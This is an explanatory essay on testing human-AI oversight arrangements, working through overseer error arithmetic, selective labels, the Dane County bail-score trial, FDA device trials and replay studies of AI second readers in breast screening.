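# Testing Human-AI Oversight Arrangements Without Experimenting on Affected People

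## What an oversight arrangement is and what a test of one must measure

Public agencies, hospitals, courts and carmakers use AI systems to make or suggest decisions about people, and they usually have a person check the output, such as a caseworker who reviews fraud flags or a safety driver who watches the road. Lawmakers often rely on this check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Finding out whether a particular check works takes evidence, but trying it on real cases means that some patients, defendants or claimants live with the results of an untested procedure. Researchers and agencies have developed several substitutes for such trials. Each relies on assumptions about some part of the check, so it helps to identify the parts first.

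An *oversight arrangement* consists of an AI system, the people who check it, the rules they follow, and the time, information and authority they have. The *overseer* is the person who may accept, change or reject the system's output. The *affected person* is someone whose interests depend on the decision but who neither operates nor oversees the system.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, having a reviewer does not in itself make oversight effective. A reviewer may even make things worse, because overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own, as Gaube and colleagues point out.

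### An everyday case

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's December 2025 public description of the software, a machine-learning model scores each request for fraud risk. An official reviews the available information for each high-risk request and approves or declines it. Other requests can go through automatically, unless a separate fraud control stops them.

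The official is the overseer here, and the claimant is the affected person. If the official turns the claimant down, the claimant may apply again but may have rent due in the meantime.

An oversight arrangement includes details that are easy to overlook. DWP, for example, does not show officials the risk score or tell them that the model made the referral, and it mixes in requests from a control group. If it instead printed "high risk of fraud" across the top of each file, the model and the officials would be the same, but the arrangement would be different and might well produce different decisions.

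The rules also determine which mistakes an official can catch. Honest claimants whom the model flags are sent to an official, who can correct the false alarm. But a fraudulent request that the model passes as low risk reaches an official only if it falls in the control group or another control picks it up, so officials can correct very few of the model's misses.

### Three systems and two rates

A test must compare the arrangement with something else. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares three systems: the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with the AI. For benefit advances, the human alone would be officials working without the model, and the AI alone would be a model that refuses every request it scores as high risk. An agency can compare the arrangement with the officials alone to learn whether the AI was worth adding,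 and with the model alone to learn whether the overseer improves decisions. The arrangement may do better than the officials alone but no better than the model alone, or the reverse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Results were better in content-creation tasks and where the humans outperformed the AI to begin with, according to MIT Sloan's account of the work. Beating the better of the two is a demanding benchmark, and a combination that falls short of it may still be useful. If the human is the better of the two, the pair can do worse than the human alone and still make fewer errors than the AI would unsupervised.

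Whether an overseer improves on the AI depends on two rates. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer corrects. The *wrongful-override rate* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer changes to something wrong.

Suppose an AI errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and an overseer corrects 60 of those errors, leaving 40. If the overseer also wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs, that adds 45 errors, for a total of 85, which is fewer than the AI's 100. If the overseer wrongly overrides 7%, that adds 63 errors, for a total of 103, and the agency would have made fewer errors without the overseer.

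In general, if the AI makes E errors in N cases, the catch rate is c and the wrongful-override rate is w, then

final errors = E(1 − c) + (N − E)w

and the overseer helps only if w is less than cE/(N − E). In the example that limit is 60/900, or about 6.7%. Two percentage points in how often an overseer second-guesses a correct output, which few agencies would notice in daily work, are enough to reverse the verdict.

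The limit also tightens as the AI improves. Suppose a new version errs in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, and the overseer still catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs.

| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Caught by the overseer | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 (5% of 900) | 85 |
| 100 | 60 | 63 (7% of 900) | 103 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 (5% of 980) | 57 |

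With the better AI, the same overseer raises the number of errors from 20 to 57. The AI's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the arrangement works. It determines E but neither of the other two quantities, and an overseer's rates may change from one version of the software to the next.

For simplicity, the arithmetic allows only two possible decisions, so rejecting a wrong output always yields the right one. In practice, a reviewer who spots a wrong payment may replace it with another wrong amount. The arithmetic also counts all errors equally, but an agency may reasonably think it worse to refuse an honest claimant than to pay a dishonest one, and would then need to weight the two errors differently. Finally, it omits how officials would perform without the software. If they would have made 80 errors, the arrangement with 85 improves on the AI but does worse than the process it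 replaced.

A test has to report both how often the overseer catches errors and how often they spoil correct outputs, because the two rates tend to move together. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who steps in on weaker cues will catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs. One who rejects everything will catch every error but also reject every correct output.

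A test therefore needs to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts review an AI's scores for teaching videos after secretly altering some of the scores. The experts rated how far they agreed with each score, and the researchers compared the ratings for 26 planted errors with those for 80 scores that were about right. If one score were drawn at random from each group, choosing the one with the lower agreement rating would identify the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure measures how well the experts could tell bad scores from good ones. It does not show how often they would correct bad scores or wrongly change good ones, since both rates depend on how much an expert has to disagree with a score before changing it.

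### Why overseers miss errors, and how the misses stay hidden

The best-known cause of a low catch rate is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes: omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice despite available evidence against it. Training can reduce the bias but does not remove it, and it persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output. Green's examples include London police using live facial recognition, who judged the software's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

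Overseers also fail by trusting the software too little. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. An agency that worried only about excessive trust, and urged its staff to disagree with the software more often, could end up with too little trust instead.

Agencies cannot detect either failure from the figures that are easiest to collect. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) observe that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality. They suggest tracking how many deliberately planted errors reviewers detect. The overseer's confidence is no better a guide. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran user studies in which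 people checked the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. With a redesigned display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

The benefit model is a less obvious example. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP counts a referral as correct when the official then declines the payment. If the model flags an honest claimant and the official wrongly refuses the request, the department still counts the referral as correct, even though both the model and the official were wrong. The department also reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control group, but that figure depends on the same officials' decisions. It is decent evidence that the model directs officials towards requests they will refuse, but it doesn't measure how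 often they refuse wrongly, which a claimant would want to know.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Better record-keeping would help with only some of this, because some of the needed facts never come into existence. To say that an overseer wrongly overrode the AI, we have to know that the AI was right, and this often depends on a *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened under a decision that nobody made.

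Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, based partly on how likely the defendant is to return to court. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and detains 30, and 7 of the 70 fail to appear. An AI system would have released the same 70 and also 20 of the 30 whom the judge detained. Between 7 and 27 of its 90 would have failed to appear, a failure rate of 8% to 30%. The court's records cannot narrow that range without added assumptions, because the 20 defendants were in jail and nobody could observe whether they would have appeared if released.

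This problem is called *selective labels*. Outcomes are missing because the decision itself determines which ones can be observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in 2017, calling the missing outcomes "a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes that phrase and finds the problem well beyond criminal justice, particularly where a decision screens people in or out.

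Real records can be misleading on this point. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) uses 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Among defendants who were denied bail, 0.01% failed to appear, typically because of an extreme event such as escape or death. A reader who took that figure at face value would conclude that the detained defendants were the most dependable in the state. Every method that Steging and Zbiegień tried for filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

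Ben-Michael and colleagues make this idea precise in a framework they applied to their own randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's decision is D = 0 for release without cash bail and D = 1 for imposing cash bail. Each defendant has two potential outcomes, Y(0) if released and Y(1) if bail is imposed, where a value of 1 means that something bad happens, such as a missed court date. The court observes only the outcome that follows the judge's actual decision. A good decision-maker sorts defendants correctly by Y(0), that is, by what each would do if released. The two possible errors are imposing bail on a defendant with Y(0) = 0 and releasing one with Y(0) = 1.

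Ordinary records can show whether a judge was right to override the AI only when the override leads to release. If the AI recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, the override can be judged by whether the defendant comes to court. If the AI recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, whether the override was correct depends on Y(0), which can't be observed because the defendant was detained. For the same reason, when the judge and the AI agree on detention, the records can't reveal a shared mistake.

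### Green's demand for evidence, and the difficulty it creates

Governments have mostly set policy on human oversight without waiting for measurements of this kind. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate human oversight of government algorithms or give guidance on it. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials must retain discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining the word precisely.

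Green argues that the policies lack empirical support, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. If the check does not work, Green argues, requiring it gives false comfort, makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, and shifts blame for the resulting harm from the agency heads and vendors who chose the system to the front-line staff who operate it. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work rather than the software.

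The first criticism is a generalisation with exceptions. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and treats how good oversight could become as an open question. But even a mixed record supports Green's practical conclusion, because if some arrangements work and others do not, an agency cannot presume that its own works.

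Green would accordingly put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that people can oversee the system as intended and that decisions improve as a result, and then obtain approval through public review. None of the policies in the survey required anyone to evaluate the people and the algorithm together before deployment. Green suggests laboratory experiments with lay participants first, then with practitioners, followed by continued monitoring once the system is in use. (No catch rate would settle Green's further objection that some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be unjust even with perfect oversight.)

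The most direct way to find out whether an arrangement works is to run it on real cases and let the decisions take effect, but this exposes people to an arrangement that nobody yet knows to work. Suppose officials working alone make 80 errors per thousand cases, and their agency tries an arrangement that turns out to make 103. By the time the agency finds out, it will have imposed 23 extra wrong decisions for every thousand cases. The people affected may not have agreed to the trial or even heard of it. The same may have been true of the pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who was struck and killed in 2018 by an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard.

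Five substitutes avoid or limit this exposure, but each leaves something untested. *Replay* runs recorded cases through the new arrangement to compute what the AI would have output, but it doesn't produce the overseer's response, which is often assumed instead. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), for example, simulates error-checking for American food benefits and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. Tests that give real overseers *recorded or invented cases* observe the human response, but without the workload and consequences of the actual job. *Shadow mode* runs the AI on live cases while nobody acts on its output, so it doesn't test how overseers would use that output or what would then happen to the affected person. *Statistical estimation from records* uses real decisions with real outcomes, but the records offer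 little evidence where the new arrangement would do something the old one never did in similar cases. A *staged rollout* puts the whole arrangement into use in steps, each with a condition for continuing. It exposes some people, and each step leaves untested the larger caseloads and different offices that come next.

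## Field experiments on real decisions

In a *field experiment*, researchers randomly assign real cases to different oversight arrangements and let the decisions take effect. This is the standard for judging replay, shadow mode and the other substitutes, because it keeps the whole arrangement intact. The usual overseers handle their normal caseload, and researchers can follow what happens to the affected people afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results too large for chance to explain must come from the arrangement.

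The Dane County trial mentioned in the previous section began in 2017. As far as its researchers know, it was the first such experiment on algorithmic risk scores in criminal courts.

### The Dane County trial

Soon after an arrest, a Dane County judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The trial tested whether a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), helps with that decision. The PSA uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history, to rate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the ratings, along with some local considerations, into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The PSA is much simpler than current AI. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), its weights appear to come from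 logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the assignment worked. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number in advance, so they had no way to steer a case into one group or the other. In both groups the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge could ignore the recommendation and made every decision. (Whether defendants should have had a say in even this much is a matter for the later section on consent and the law.)

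Assignment continued until the end of 2019. The published results, which the researchers present as interim, cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the decisions in each group. The judge did not see the recommendation in the cases without the score, so any agreement with it came from the judge's own reading of the case.

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the score | With the score |
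|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. This rise of about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge evidently read the printouts and sometimes acted on them. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, so the advice seems to have affected which defendants got cash bail more than how many did.

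Those changes did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the judge's error rate with and without the score, overall or among male, female, white or non-white defendants. They also found no good evidence that the judge was picking the right recommendations to override.

### Comparing error rates that nobody can observe

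Because of selective labels, nobody knows the judge's error rate in either group, but researchers can still calculate the difference between the two rates with a few lines of algebra.

As before, D is the judge's decision (0 for a signature bond, 1 for cash bail), Y = 1 is a bad outcome and Y(0) is the outcome if released. Adding harmful releases to needless bail gives

misclassification rate = P(D=0, Y=1) + P(D=1, Y(0)=0)

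Court records supply the first term but not the second. However, the judge either releases or imposes bail on every defendant who would have behaved well, so the second term equals all such defendants minus the ones the judge released:

P(D=1, Y(0)=0) = P(Y(0)=0) − P(D=0, Y=0)

Putting this into the first line gives

misclassification rate = P(D=0, Y=1) + P(Y(0)=0) − P(D=0, Y=0)

The middle term, the share of defendants who would behave well if released, is unknown. It depends only on the defendants, so random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, and it cancels when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The remaining terms concern only defendants whom the judge released, and the court knows what they did. If both groups contain the same number of harmless defendants and the judge released more of them in one group, the judge must have imposed needless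 bail on fewer of them there.

The first report by Imai and colleagues uses a slightly earlier version of the data, but it includes the counts needed to do the calculation for new crimes.

| | Without the score (943) | With the score (948) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a new crime | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) | −1.07 points |
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) | +0.67 points |

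With the score, the error rate changes by −1.07 − 0.67, a drop of about 1.7 points. The same calculation gives an increase of 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2.0 points for violent crime. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

The finding of no significant improvement also leaves room for a modest benefit or a modest harm. Without adjustment for defendants' characteristics, the 95% confidence interval for new crimes runs from roughly 9 points better to 5.5 points worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their own estimates, which do adjust, as relatively precise. But in the previous section's benefit example, a two-point change in how often officials overrode correct outputs was enough to reverse the verdict on the arrangement. A trial like this one would need something like 25,000 hearings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change in the judge's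 error rate. The whole Dane County trial enrolled about 4,700.

### What the method assumes

The cancellation works only if the court provided the advice at random and every type of case had some chance of falling in either group (statisticians call this *overlap*). Both conditions hold by design, because every case had a 50% chance of receiving the advice.

It also requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This is plausible because defendants normally don't know whether the judge has seen a score, but it could fail. A judge might tell a defendant about a high score and frighten them into behaving. More likely, the score could change the conditions of release. Dane County judges can also order monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders, which the analysis leaves out. If the score prompts the judge to add monitoring to some signature bonds, and monitored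 defendants commit fewer crimes, then "what the defendant would do if released" is no longer the same in the two groups, and the middle term does not cancel. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The method requires no assumptions about the judge's reasons, so the comparison is valid even if the judge reacts to something missing from the data, such as a lawyer's remark or the defendant's manner. This is a large advantage over studies of ordinary court records. Imai and colleagues lost this advantage when they asked how the advice affected defendants who would offend only if released, as opposed to those who would offend regardless or not at all. To estimate the size of those effects, they had to assume that the data included everything relevant the judge knew, which they thought might well be false. Their estimates suggested that the score made the judge more lenient towards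 women and stricter with higher-risk men, but this is much weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The method's definition of an error is also open to question, because it depends only on Y(0), whether the defendant would offend without cash bail. If a defendant would offend with or without bail, the method counts bail as the correct decision, even though it didn't prevent the crime. Of the 481 defendants who had to post cash bail, 110 committed a new crime, some perhaps after paying and going home.

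### The score without the judge

Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder because the trial had no group in which the PSA made the decisions. Researchers can calculate what the PSA would have recommended in every case, but they cannot always find out whether the recommendation was right.

Cases where the judge and the PSA agree don't affect the comparison, since both are right or both are wrong. The group without the score has two kinds of disagreement. In 195 cases the PSA favoured bail and the judge released the defendant, so the outcome shows which of them was right. In the other 89 the PSA favoured release and the judge imposed bail, so nobody knows what the defendants would have done if released. In those 89 cases, the judge made 89 fewer errors than the PSA if all the defendants would have offended, and 89 more if none would have. The gap between those extremes is 178 errors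 in 943 cases, or 19 percentage points.

The other group of cases narrows this range to less than 15 points. Random assignment gives that group the same mix of defendants, and in that group the judge released a few more of the people whom the PSA would have released, which reveals more of the missing outcomes. Accounting for defendants' characteristics can narrow the range further, but no amount of data from this design would reduce it to a single number.

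Even so, the range was narrow enough to be informative. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would impose needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. Whether it is worse overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a crime by someone released. For new crimes, the judge is clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that, the comparison is inconclusive. For violent crimes, the threshold in the preprint of the same work is 0.35, so the judge is clearly better even if the two errors count equally. The PSA was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

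### A trial of one judge

Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the trial. Although the trial covered 1,891 cases, its confidence intervals describe only how the results might vary across other hearings before the same judge, not how they might vary with other judges.

The effect of advice depends heavily on who receives it. A judge who ignored every printout would decide exactly as before, while one who followed every printout would produce the same decisions as the PSA alone, including its extra needless bail. The Dane County judge was somewhere in between, and the trial doesn't show where other judges would fall. It supports the conclusion that this score did not detectably improve this judge's decisions, but not that risk scores don't help judges.

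Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the broader literature and concluded that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Dane County result fits that pattern. Their review was not exhaustive, however, and most of the evidence comes from the United States and concerns old-fashioned scores with limited predictive power. The pretrial tools in one systematic review would correctly rank a defendant who goes on to fail (by missing court, for instance) as riskier than one who does not about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Advice of that quality may not help an experienced judge much, and better advice might have a larger effect.

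### Spillover from one case to the next

Having a single judge also makes it less safe to assume, as the algebra above does, that advice in one case does not affect decisions in another. The same person decided both the odd-numbered and the even-numbered cases, presumably often on the same day. If the judge learned from the printouts that missed court dates are a strong warning sign, the judge may have applied that lesson to defendants without a printout too. Decisions in the two groups would then look more alike than they should, and the trial would understate the score's effect.

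Raji and Liu describe several ways in which earlier cases could affect a judge's willingness to follow a tool's advice. That willingness may rise if the tool is nearly always there, and fall if the tool flags too many people as high risk or the judge sees it make mistakes. In the simplest version of the first model, the judge ignores the tool until it has accompanied more than a certain share of past cases, and follows it from then on. If that share is 60%, a properly randomised trial that provides advice in half of all cases never reaches the threshold and finds no effect. When the court then adopts the tool for every case, the judge starts following every recommendation, contrary to what the trial predicted.

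Raji and Liu support these models with research from psychology and with simulations on the Dane County data, but they did not observe the judge behaving this way. Imai and colleagues used only each defendant's first arrest and reported a check that found no sign of spillover. But using only first arrests keeps the same defendant from appearing twice; it doesn't keep the judge from remembering earlier cases. Since about half the cases had a printout throughout, the data contain almost no information about how the judge would behave if all of them did.

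A better design would randomise twice, first setting the share of each judge's cases that come with advice (a quarter, say, or all of them) and then choosing which cases those are. Researchers could then see whether judges who get advice more often follow it more readily. Economists already use this design when they expect people in a trial to affect one another. However, it needs many judges, and so a much larger trial.

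### Rare harms, slow changes and new software

Even a field experiment with many overseers may record too few of the most serious harms to compare, because those harms tend to be rare. In Dane County, 49 defendants in the group without the score committed a new violent crime, against 60 in the group with it. The rate was 1.1 percentage points higher with the score, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point lower to 3 points higher, so a court can't tell from the trial whether the score increases or reduces violent crime. Rarer harms may not show up at all. If the advice caused a disaster in one case out of 2,000, there would probably be none among 948 cases.

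Overseers' habits can also take longer to change than a trial lasts. A judge who has had a risk score for five years may read the police account less carefully than one who has had it for five months. The trial itself may prevent this, because deciding every other case without the score keeps a judge in practice, and full adoption would remove those unaided cases.

Results may not carry over to places that use the same software in a different arrangement. Wisconsin has no bail bond industry, so defendants cannot pay a bondsman to post bail for them, and a given bail amount may keep more people in jail there than elsewhere. Some states require judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, while others also require them to weigh the risk of new crimes. The formula that turns PSA ratings into a recommendation also varies with local resources.

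Software also changes faster than trials finish. The analysis that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in September 2025, nearly six years after the last case was assigned, still used interim data. The delay mattered little for the PSA, which is a fixed formula, but a commercial AI product might have gone through a dozen versions in that time.

Researchers can use data from an old trial to evaluate a new system. They run the system on the recorded cases and calculate bounds on how it would do alone, as they did for the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and found that it too would have imposed needless bail far more often than the judge. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result is mainly of interest as a demonstration. The old data can't show how the judge would respond to the new system's advice, so an agency that replaces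 the AI in an oversight arrangement has to test the overseer again.

### How few field experiments there are

Given these costs, field experiments are unsurprisingly scarce, even in medicine, where randomised trials are routine for drugs. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. Most of these devices support a clinician who makes the final decision, and 78% are for radiology.

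| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcomes evaluated | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes here include death, serious illness and the ability to function in daily life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was instead something like diagnostic accuracy, which describes the device and may show little about what clinicians did with it. A registered trial is also not necessarily a field experiment in the sense used here, since 62% of the studies were observational. An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices cleared through 2023. Their documents gave a study type for 368 devices, and it was a randomised trial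 for only 6.

The true number of devices tested on patients is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and publications through automated searches, so they could easily have missed a trial that a hospital or university ran after the device reached the market. Raji and Liu cite a 2022 survey of 41 randomised trials of machine-learning tools in health care. A later section discusses trials in Copenhagen and Sweden whose results can be compared with earlier, safer tests. But even if the true number were twenty times higher, more than 95% of the authorised devices would have no such evidence.

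Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives for the shortage of rigorous trials. Most AI devices reach the American market after the maker shows "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, which may never have had a rigorous trial. Insurers then pay for cleared devices whether or not evidence shows that patients do better. A company that ran a large trial would bear the cost and risk a bad result while its competitors were already selling their devices.

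## Replaying past cases through a new arrangement

An agency that cannot run a field experiment for every new version of its software can replay its past cases through each version instead. No one reviews these cases again, so researchers have to copy the human decisions from the record or make assumptions about them.

Breast screening provides good examples, because screening programmes record each reader's opinion and often learn years later who had cancer. In Britain and many other countries, two trained readers examine every mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, another reader or a panel settles the case, a step called *arbitration*. Suppose a screening service wants an AI system to replace the second reader. A replay of that arrangement has five steps:

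1. Freeze the record, keeping only what the readers could have known on the day.
2. Run the AI on every case, with its threshold for recall fixed in advance.
3. Apply the new routing rule. If the AI and the first reader agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration.
4. Fill in the human steps. The first reader's opinion is on file for every case, but an arbiter's opinion is on file only if the case went to arbitration at the time.
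5. Compare the resulting decisions with what later happened to each woman.

Running the AI and applying the rule only require computation. Most of the problems come from the human decisions that have to be filled in and from the archive of past cases.

### A simulation with 275,900 mammograms

In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran this replay on 275,900 screening cases from 177,882 women in Britain and Hungary. The cases dated from 2009 to 2019, and the AI was a commercial product called Mia.

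With the AI as second reader, 12.3% of cases needed arbitration, compared with 3.3% with two human readers. That is about 25,000 more cases. In many of them, the two human readers had originally agreed, so no arbiter had seen the images. Sharma and colleagues used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the human second reader's opinion, which matched the first reader's.

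This limits what the simulation can find. Suppose both human readers saw nothing and the AI flags a tumour. The case goes to arbitration, but no arbiter's opinion is on file, so the simulation uses the second reader's decision, which was not to recall the woman. The simulated arbiter therefore overrules the AI in every such case. More generally, whenever the AI disagrees with the first reader, the simulated decision is the same as the historical one. The AI can change a woman's result only by agreeing with a first reader whom the arbiters had overruled.

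Detection rates therefore could change only slightly, and they did. At the British sites, the new arrangement found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 cases, against 8.8 for two human readers. On its own, the AI flagged 111 of the 373 recorded *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds, while the first readers had flagged 26. But only 27 of the AI's 111 were still flagged after the simulated arbitration.

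Sharma and colleagues think their detection figures are probably a lower bound. Real arbiters have more information than a second reader and often take more time, so they might have sided with the AI on some of those cancers. The scoring also penalised the AI by counting any tumour it spotted but no doctor ever diagnosed as a false alarm. However, the researchers acknowledge they assumed that arbiters would decide the same way whether the dissenting opinion came from a colleague or from software.

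The other main result was a fall in human workload of 30.0% to 44.8%. This range comes from two assumptions about how long arbitration takes, and it isn't a margin of statistical error. The AI saves one reading per case and adds 0.09 arbitrations per case. If one arbitration takes as long as k readings, then

saving = (1 − 0.09k) / (2 + 0.033k)

where the denominator is the old workload of two readings per case plus the old arbitrations.

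| Time for one arbitration | Reduction in human workload |
|---|---|
| Same as one reading | 44.8% |
| Four readings | 30.0% |
| Five readings | 25.4% |
| Eleven readings | about 0% |

Sharma and colleagues considered values of k up to four. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used five, based on an earlier British study in which an arbitration took an average of 132 seconds and a single reading took 25. The saving is probably real but may be closer to a quarter than a half.

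### When people did the arbitration

Kelly and colleagues replayed the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services through a Google AI system. They had no arbitration decisions for the new disagreements between the AI and the first reader, so they counted the cancers that would have reached arbitration or further tests, without modelling what the arbiters would do. By this measure, replacing the second reader with the AI raised detection by 17.7% at services that send every recall to arbitration, from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women. At the other services the rise was 20.2%.

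So one replay assumed that arbiters would never side with the AI against two human readers, and the other counted every cancer the AI flagged as a gain. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, found out what arbiters actually do. They used the same Google system and two of the same five services, and had 22 screening readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases. (The next section deals with fresh human readings of this kind.)

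| Type of cancer | Readers | Flagged by at least one reader | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer | Two humans | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Interval cancer | Human and AI | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening round | Two humans | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Found at the next screening round | Human and AI | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The AI flagged many cancers years early, but the arbiters dismissed most of those flags. After arbitration, nearly all of the modelled gain had disappeared. The arrangement with the AI detected 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women and the one with two human readers detected 7.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The arbiters also correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it recommended recalling a woman who had no cancer, so they weren't simply hostile to the software.

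Some of the gain in the replay is not real. Warren and colleagues examined 84 cancers that the AI had flagged and the arbiters had dismissed, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. A replay that checks only whether the AI flagged a woman who had cancer counts those 36 as successes. But an arbiter who looks at the marked spot sees healthy tissue and reasonably dismisses the flag.

Replay did much better at predicting the amount of arbitration. The arbitration rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the one that arbitrates every recall. Warren and colleagues describe these increases as broadly in line with earlier simulations. The number of disagreements depends only on the AI's output and the first reader's opinion, and a replay has both. Replay becomes unreliable when a person would have to respond to something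 new.

### Faults in the archive

Problems in the records can spoil even a replay with no human steps to fill in. One common fault is that the case file includes information from after the decision. A benefit file may contain a note from a fraud investigation that began two months after the payment, and an AI that reads the note will appear better at detecting fraud than it is. Warren and colleagues had to guard against this with their human arbiters. The original paperwork showed how each case had ended, so research radiographers copied the readers' opinions and diagrams onto clean forms by hand.

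Later information can also enter through the AI's training. Sharma and colleagues included only women whose data had not been used to develop the product. This is harder to ensure with a general-purpose language model, whose developer may not disclose the training data. For example, the training data for a model trained in 2026 may include the outcome of a well-publicised court case from 2022.

The recorded human opinions can be contaminated too. At the sites Sharma and colleagues studied, second readers could look at the first reader's opinion before giving their own. That probably kept human disagreement low, and it may explain part of the jump in arbitration when an AI without access to the first opinion replaced the second reader.

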